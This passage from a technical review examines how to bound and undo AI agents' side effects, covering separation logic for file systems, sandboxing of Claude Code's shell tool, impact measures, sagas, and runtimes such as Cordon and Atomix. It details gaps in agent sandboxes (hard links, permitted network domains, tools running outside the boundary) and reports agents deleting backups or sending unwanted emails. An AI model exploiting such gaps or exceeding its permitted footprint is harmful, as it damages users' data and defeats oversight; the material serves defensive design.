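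This method covers only paths that run straight down from the root. Paths can also contain "..", which leads up to the parent directory, and symbolic links, which are files that redirect a command to another path, so a path may pass through directories that don't contain its target. For example, /usr/lib/tex/../latex leads to the directory /usr/lib/latex, but removing tex breaks this path even though latex is unchanged.

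Ntzik and Gardner, in *Reasoning about the POSIX File System*, published in 2015, describe this as a local update with a global effect. They found that path promises don't extend to such cases, because the update itself may break the path. Their new logic gives each directory entry a permission. The value 1 permits updates and a fraction permits only reading. The value 0, a *shadow permission*, means that a path runs through an entry that exists now but may be gone after the command. The frame rule changes as well:

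    from    {P} C {Q}
    infer   {P * R} C {Q ⊛ R}

The symbol ⊛ (a star with a hat in the paper) combines Q and R after discarding anything in R that the update has made out of date. Suppose C removes /usr/lib/tex, and R describes the directory /usr/local by the path /usr/lib/tex/../../local. The ordinary frame rule would leave R unchanged, including the path that no longer works. The new rule keeps the directory and shortens its path to /usr/lib/../local. If the program's next command uses the old path, the verifier can't prove that command's precondition.

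The logic exposed a fault in the standard command for deleting a directory with all its contents. A simple version uses the path it received to delete each entry in turn and then the directory itself. Suppose the directory /tmp/a contains b and e, and the command receives the path /tmp/a/b/../../a. Once it has deleted b, every path through b is broken, so e survives if b was deleted first, and if b was deleted last, the directory is empty but the command can't remove it. Ntzik and Gardner found similar faults in the versions in GNU Coreutils and FreeBSD, which emptied a directory without removing it. They fix the simple version by first calling realpath, which converts any valid path into one without ".." or links.

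A checker for an agent can do the same before it compares a path with the task footprint. Software is often installed so that /opt/widget is a link to the current version, say /opt/widget-1.8. A user who permits changes to /opt/widget has therefore permitted changes to version 1.8. Ntzik and Gardner used their logic to specify a simplified installer for this arrangement. It either installs the new version completely and keeps the older versions intact, or leaves the file system as it was.

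Resolving a path doesn't always show which file a tool will change. A file can have two ordinary names, called hard links, and neither points to the other, so realpath can't connect them. A checker has to compare inode numbers, which identify the files themselves. Other programs can also change where a path leads. Ntzik, da Rocha Pinto and colleagues explain in *A Concurrent Specification of POSIX File Systems* (2018) that the system looks up a path one component at a time, and that another program may rename a directory between two lookups. A command can therefore succeed with a path that never existed as a whole. If a checker resolves a path and the tool then resolves it again, the checker may approve one file and the tool may change another.

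### Hiding the state behind an invariant

Programmers often leave state out of a specification on purpose. O’Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009), in *Separation and Information Hiding*, show when this is safe. Their first example is a memory manager. Simplified to single cells, its public specifications are

    {emp}     alloc   {x ↦ −}
    {x ↦ −}   free    {emp}

The manager keeps a list of unused cells, which neither triple mentions. alloc takes a cell from the list (or gets a new one from the system if the list is empty), and free puts a cell back. The *hypothetical frame rule* justifies the omission. Let k be one of the module's procedures, C a program that calls it, and R an invariant that describes the hidden state:

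    from    a proof of {P} C {Q} that assumes {P1} k {Q1}
    infer   a proof of {P * R} C {Q * R} that assumes {P1 * R} k {Q1 * R}

C may not change any variable in R except by calling k. In the two-part model, R describes u. Each procedure must restore R, and R must be enough for every procedure to meet its public specification. u itself may change, as the manager's list does on almost every call. The website tools fail this test because publish needs a live login and check ends it. If check logged the agent back in before it finished, no specification would need to name the login.

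Without the rule, every program that uses the manager would have to include the list in its own proof, and a change to the manager's design would affect them all. The rule requires that only the manager touch the hidden state. Calling free transfers ownership of the cell to the manager, so the proof rules reject any later write to it by the program, even one that wouldn't damage the list.

The invariant R must also be precise, as a lock's invariant must be, so a specifier can't use "true" as the invariant to cover state they can't describe. O'Hearn and colleagues show that if "true" were allowed, the hypothetical frame rule could prove that a do-nothing procedure never returns.

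File systems offer less protection than a program's memory. Ntzik and colleagues call a file system a *public namespace* because a program can by default reach any part of it, and no thread can hide a part from the rest of the system. Their example is a lock file, which exists to show other programs that something is in use. Their specification is valid only under a *context invariant*, which requires that the path stay fixed and that programs add or remove the file only through the lock's own operations, but nothing enforces this. An agent that clears out old temporary files may delete a lock file, and a second program can then start work while the first is still relying on exclusive use.

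### Naming everything else

A specifier who can't describe u can still give it a single name, such as *rest*. The website's tools would then have the declarations

    check      reads draft, rest   writes draft, rest
    publish    reads draft, rest   writes page, rest

These are true and useful, because a planner can see from them that `check` may affect something `publish` reads. The agent should therefore confirm that `publish` still works before relying on it.

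As with an opaque web service treated as one piece of state, the frame rule has nothing left to protect outside v. The name is also useless in a task footprint, because it permits changes to everything the user forgot to mention. Separate names for each service, such as "the hosting account" and "the calendar", would preserve some facts, but only if no service acts on another, and a calendar that sends email already does.

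### Confining the tool

A sandbox limits what a program can access while it runs. The user lists what the agent may access, and any attempt to access something else fails, even if nobody has a name for it. The sandbox therefore produces an actual error where separation logic has only a theoretical fault.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes such a boundary for shell commands run by its coding agent, Claude Code. The user chooses which files and network domains the commands can touch, and the operating system enforces the choice for each command and every process it starts. According to Anthropic, commands can change files in the current working directory but not outside it, and they reach the internet only through a controlled connection. If the agent tries to exceed these limits, the user is notified and can allow it. This gives run_shell the limited footprint it lacked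 in the budget-meeting example.

Anthropic acknowledges that this sandbox leaves much reachable. It covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools, its hooks (commands that users attach to events in the program) and any connected MCP servers run outside it, though other arrangements can put the whole program inside a boundary. Inside the boundary, the agent can still damage the project it is working on, and any network access may leak data that the agent can read. Hard links create another gap in a boundary based on directories. If a file in the project has a second name outside it, a permitted write changes the file under both names.

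Confinement protects unnamed state well on the user's machine but poorly inside a permitted network service, which is its largest gap. Anthropic explains that the sandbox's built-in proxy checks the name of the host that a command contacts but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Allowing a host therefore allows everything that the service will do for this agent. If the user allows the hosting company's domain, the agent can reach the login, the subscribers' emails and any stored data. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use web browsers, filters individual requests, because any change to a website's data has to arrive as a request, but somebody still has to know what each request does.

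*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on sandboxes, permissions and related topics. Every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy. No paper on access control addresses an agent that goes beyond its task without meaning harm. A boundary can also be too narrow to work in. According to Rashidi, the designers of the YoloFS file system read 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests.

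### Comparing snapshots

A snapshot records part of the state so that a person or program can compare it with a later one. The comparison can reveal changes within the recorded part that nobody had named in advance. Snapshots of every disk would have revealed the deletions through Windows junctions, even to a user who had never heard of junctions. Snapshots are also becoming fast enough to take often. Rashidi describes a system, DeltaBox, that takes one in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed since the last.

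The comparison finds changes only in the recorded part. A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't include the login at the hosting company or the subscribers' inboxes, so the disk looks the same whether or not 120,000 emails went out. A wider snapshot can show too many changes, because a busy machine constantly writes logs and temporary files, and other programs make changes of their own. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, which takes the same knowledge as writing a footprint, although recognizing an unwanted change in a list is easier than thinking of it beforehand.

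An ordinary comparison also comes too late to prevent a change. YoloFS stages the agent's changes to files, holding them so that somebody can review them before they take effect. Staging works for files because the agent can continue with the staged copy. It works less well for a call whose answer the agent needs, such as a booking, because the service has to act before it can reply.

### Penalising change in general

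Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, have tried to discourage side effects without listing them. An *impact measure* subtracts a penalty from the reward:

    reward for the task  −  λ × d(state now, state if the agent had done nothing)

The term d measures difference, and λ sets its weight. The designer doesn't have to foresee any particular side effect, but must choose what d compares. Suppose the agent publishes one page, the site emails its subscribers, and d counts the items that differ.

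| Description of the state | Items that differ |
|---|---|
| The website's files | 1 |
| The files and each subscriber's inbox | 4,001 |
| The files and whether subscribers have heard about the page | 2 |

For the same action, the emails add no penalty under the first description, but under the second they add one so large that the agent may never publish. The choice of description therefore largely determines which effects count, much as the vocabulary does in a footprint. The penalty also applies to the change the user asked for, and it doesn't set a firm limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty.

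Later measures assess what the agent could still do instead of counting differences. *Relative reachability*, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Either could detect the lost login even though the footprint cannot name it. For example, if one of the other goals is to have a particular text on the page, calling check makes that goal harder to achieve, so the agent is penalised. This works only if the agent can predict the loss, perhaps because it has tried the two tools in that order before. Researchers developed these measures in small simulated worlds, where an agent can gain such experience with little harm, but on a real website it would have to break the login to gain it.

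The emails are harder to detect. They don't affect what the agent can do with the draft or the page, so a penalty based on those abilities is zero. To penalize the emails, the designer would have to add a goal that depends on the subscribers' inboxes, which would require a way to describe those inboxes.

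## Can undoing effects replace bounding them?

If somebody could take back the website's 120,000 emails, it would matter less that the specification had no name for the subscribers' inboxes. Another way to control an agent might be to let it act freely, look at what it did, and then keep or reverse all of it. Databases have worked like this for decades.

### Transactions and sagas

A transaction is a group of operations that either commits, which makes all its changes permanent, or aborts, which leaves no effect. Databases usually achieve this property, called atomicity, with a recovery log that stores the old value of each item so that an abort can restore it.

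*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains why undoing a transaction's changes may not be enough. If a second transaction has already read a changed value, the database must abort that transaction too, and then any that read from it. To prevent these cascading aborts, most databases hide a transaction's changes until it commits. Other transactions may then have to wait, which is acceptable for a few milliseconds but not while an agent spends 20 minutes planning a trip.

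Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a *saga*. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, and other people's work can come in between. The system guarantees that either every step completes or *compensating actions* amend the part that did. A compensating action is a later action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one that the system can no longer roll back. If the third step of a saga fails, the system typically runs

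    T1   T2   (T3 fails)   C2   C1

where C1 compensates for T1 and C2 for T2.

Since others can see the result of T1 before C1 runs, C1 can't simply restore the old value. Suppose a shop has 10 lamps in stock, and an agent records a delivery of 5 that was meant for another shop, raising the stock figure to 15. A customer then buys 2, which makes it 13, before anybody notices the mistake. Restoring the figure to 10 would drop the sale from the count. Subtracting 5 gives 8, the figure the shop would have had without the mistaken delivery. A key test of compensation in Korth, Levy and Silberschatz is this kind of comparison with an imagined run that leaves out the cancelled transaction.

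The test passes here because addition and subtraction commute, so their order makes no difference. But suppose the customer had bought 12 lamps. The same compensation would leave a stock of −2, because the sale was possible only with the mistaken delivery. The shop would then have to cancel the sale or find two more lamps. In general, compensation guarantees a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the mistake.

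Korth, Levy and Silberschatz also require a compensating action to finish once it has started. An agent can't count on this when that action is a call to somebody else's service. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation, with its own permissions and its own ways of failing.

### A trip on 1,500 euros

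Trofimov and Novikov, who also did the census of tool annotations, give the example of an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the plan and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

A footprint that listed the two bookings would have allowed both. A spending limit, like the tokens for the shared quota, would have refused whichever booking came second. But if the flight came first, the user would be left with a flight and only 600 euros for a hotel. The agent needed both prices before it paid for either. If both services offer a quote that changes nothing, the agent can reject the plan at 1,600 euros before it has made any booking to undo.

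### Eight anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov identify eight ways the surviving effects can fail to match the task's outcome. In their model, the runtime (the software that carries out the agent's calls) may lack information about what has happened in the world.

| Source | Anomaly | Example | What the tool must offer to exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown outcome | Duplicated effect | A payment succeeds but the reply is lost, so the runtime pays again | Recognition of a repeated request |
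| Unknown outcome | Missing effect | The runtime assumes a payment succeeded, but it didn't | A reliable answer about what happened, and a joint commit if the task needs several effects |
| Unknown outcome | Orphaned compensation | The runtime requests a refund without knowing whether the payment succeeded | A reliable answer before compensation starts |
| Workflow structure | Residue | The flight survives after the agent abandons the trip | A cancellation that works, or a way to hold the effect back |
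| Workflow structure | Premature effect | A job offer goes out, and then the manager refuses approval | A quote, a trial run or a hold that expires |
| Workflow structure | Contaminated effect | One plan reserves a room, another sends invitations naming it, and the agent drops the first plan | Lasting identifiers that show which effects depend on which, and control over when they commit |
| Interaction with others | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible updates to the same document | A declaration of which operations commute, or a mediator that puts them in order |
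| Interaction with others | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an order before the agent withdraws it | Control over who can see the effect, and when |

A single lost reply can lead to any of the three anomalies with an unknown outcome, depending on whether the runtime retries, continues or requests a refund. Inside a database, this uncertainty is temporary because the participants run a protocol that resolves it. An outside service usually hasn't agreed to such a protocol, but it can help by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognise a repeated request. The runtime can't provide this protection alone, because its own record of the request doesn't make the service ignore a repeat.

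The four standard MCP annotations can't fully express any of these capabilities. A newer, experimental MCP feature lets a tool return a reference that the caller can use to check how a long task ended. This helps when the outcome is unknown, but the reply containing the reference can also get lost.

### Where black-box calls run out

A better runtime can't always make up for what a tool lacks. Trofimov and Novikov describe four points where a runtime that sees only requests and replies cannot give a general guarantee:

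- After a lost reply, every way of finishing the task carries a risk unless the tool can settle what happened. Trying again may pay twice, carrying on may leave a bill unpaid, and a refund may return money that nobody spent. Stopping without a refund may leave a payment standing. Waiting avoids the choice but doesn't finish the task.
- If two irreversible effects conflict and their order matters, no general method can repair the result. Something has to put them in order beforehand.
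- Once an outsider has acted on an effect, withdrawing the effect doesn't withdraw the reaction.
- Several irreversible effects at different services can't take place as one. If the agent buys a non-refundable flight and the purchase of a non-refundable concert ticket then fails, it may be unable either to finish or to go back. To avoid this, the services themselves must offer a first step in which each promises to complete the purchase on request.

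Trofimov and Novikov argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work. The limits on lost replies and joint effects are versions of old problems in distributed computing. The catalogue also leaves out planning errors, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city. A runtime reverses a task only if it receives a signal that the task went wrong.

### Cordon checks before it commits

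Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a runtime that delays the decision until it can examine the whole task. It handles changes in three stages:

1. Changes to local files go into *shadow state*, a separate version of the files that the agent sees as if the changes were real. Messages and other outward effects wait in an *outbox*.
2. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the proposed changes, the waiting effects and the data they came from against a policy.
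3. If the check succeeds, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises the failures, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call is routine. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can stop the message even if the message no longer contains the text of the key.

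Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. Without protection, the effect took place in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, prevented it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45.

The comparison favours Cordon because the rules it enforces also define what counts as a violation in the workflows, which the researchers built by combining nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk. Each workflow faced only one imitation defence, so the figure of 14 doesn't measure what several defences would catch together. The perfect score is good evidence that Cordon applies its rules as designed, but weak evidence about risks its designers didn't think of. Cordon completed about as many harmless tasks as the unprotected agent on subsets of two standard benchmarks.

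The rollback test used scripted failures with no language model, so its results are easier to interpret.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median file differences left | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset left untracked files behind. Adding a cleanup step removed those files but did not undo a change in file permissions. Cordon's rollback is quick partly because it does its bookkeeping before anything fails. The failed step, rollback and resumption together took 179 ms with Cordon, compared with 100 to 111 ms with the Git methods.

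Cordon still needs a rule about which changes are acceptable. One of its rules limits how many files a task may delete, but that wouldn't stop an agent that deletes only .env.old. A task footprint could supply a better rule. Cordon runs shell commands in a temporary copy of the project and lists the files that change, so it could compare that list with the files the user permitted. The checker would then no longer have to predict the effects of a run_shell command from its text. The footprint would still set the limit, but Cordon would check it after the trial run and before the real files change.

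This works only for effects that Cordon can hold back. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon may not cover plugins it doesn't support or tools with effects it can't observe.

### Atomix and compensation alone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles calls whose answers the agent needs differently. In its version of the trip, the system makes refundable bookings at once, so the agent receives real confirmation numbers. It holds the confirmation email and reports it to the agent as queued. If a later step fails, the system cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

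A transaction must be *sealed* before it can commit, after which it can add nothing more to its list of reads and effects. Atomix then waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished. If that work changed something the transaction read, Atomix aborts the transaction and tries again. These rules address conflicts between agents that share resources, and Atomix does not have to hold a lock while a model plans.

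The researchers tested 500 cases in which a task failed and an email should not have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restore the agent's earlier state and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Two other methods that also hold emails back sent none by mistake once they were configured for the email tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The saga failed because no compensating action can unsend an email.

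Atomix's own result depends on the tool's label and on the footprint declared for each tool, meaning the resources that a call may read or change. Although Atomix is designed partly to undo effects, somebody still has to bound them correctly. If a declaration is too wide, tasks wait for each other unnecessarily. In a separate test where declarations were too narrow, Atomix let through 66 violations in 200 attempts.

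*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a runtime based on compensation. The paper criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the inputs for compensating calls. A model that supplied the wrong booking number could cancel somebody else's trip. The next table follows Trofimov and Novikov's reading of what each system is meant to exclude. It doesn't report test results, and a "yes" assumes that the tools' declarations are true and any compensation succeeds.

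| Anomaly | Atomix | Cordon | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | partly | partly | no |
| Missing effect | no | no | no |
| Orphaned compensation | partly | partly | no |
| Residue | yes | yes | partly |
| Premature effect | yes | partly | no |
| Contaminated effect | yes | no | no |
| Conflicting effects | partly | no | no |
| Phantom compensation | no | no | no |

Atomix covers the most, but it can't release two irreversible effects as a single unit. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, it stops and reports which one took place. Systems that can undo any of their effects are still uncommon in this field. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

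### The footprint of a rollback

A system can restore only the state it has recorded, and only if the record survives. Let *changed* be the locations that an action writes, *recorded* the locations whose old values the system saved, and *record* the place where it keeps those values. Restoring the old values requires at least

    changed ⊆ recorded     and     changed ∩ record = ∅

Both conditions limit the action's write footprint. In separation logic, the backup has to be part of the frame:

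    {P * backup}  C  {Q * backup}

The deletion at PocketOS broke the second condition because it put both the volume and its backups out of the customer's reach. Cordon's snapshots of shell commands skip some folders to save time, including .git, which holds a project's version history. A command's changes to that history are therefore outside the recorded state.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set further requirements for exact restoration. Whoever restores the state must already have permission to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They also tested undoing an agent's edit to one paragraph of a file after somebody else had legitimately edited another. Restoring the saved file brought back the original text exactly but erased the later edit. A *three-way merge*, which compares both versions with the saved original,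 removed only the agent's edit. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file alone for a person to sort out.

Ordinary undo commands also missed less visible state. After an agent made a Git commit during a merge, the documented way to undo it restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost text in a more elaborate editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results can't show how often undo fails in practice.

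An agent's memory seems easier to restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats it as always reversible because a system can cut the context back to an earlier point. But cutting the context doesn't undo the disclosure of a confidential file that has already reached the model's host.

### Reverse, delay or prevent

The right method depends on whether anybody can reverse the effect and whether the agent can continue without the real reply.

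| | The agent can continue without the reply | The agent needs the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can reverse the effect | Reverse or delay: editing a private file | Reverse: booking a refundable hotel |
| Nobody can reverse the effect | Delay: sending a confirmation email | Prevent: making an offer in a negotiation |

Reversal suits private files and refundable bookings if the system has recorded what it needs to undo the effect and can handle changes made since. The user must also be able to accept the effect while it lasts and any cost of cancelling it. Data analysis often meets these conditions because much of it happens in a workspace that nobody else uses. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes a runtime for data analysis agents. The runtime passes on the effects of each stage only after validation.

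Relatively few tools may have effects that can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 MCP tools, of which 203 change something. Of these, they classed 31 as fully restorable, 18 as possible to compensate for at a known, limited cost, and 115 as irreversible. The ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the others moved towards "harder to undo".

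Delay works for emails and publications that the agent can prepare in full before anyone sees them. It gives a person or a checker time to stop them, but the reviewer still needs a rule for deciding which ones to stop. Delay can't help in a negotiation, because the agent has to make an offer to learn the other side's answer. It also can't help when the agent must read a secret to continue, or when a tool acts outside the runtime's control. In these cases, the call has to be allowed or blocked before it runs, and a footprint can specify which calls to allow.

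A tool's design can move an effect from one group to another. The decision to book a non-refundable flight has to be made before the agent pays. But if the airline offers a free hold that expires, the agent can reserve a seat, check the hotel price and let the hold lapse if the total is over 1,500 euros.
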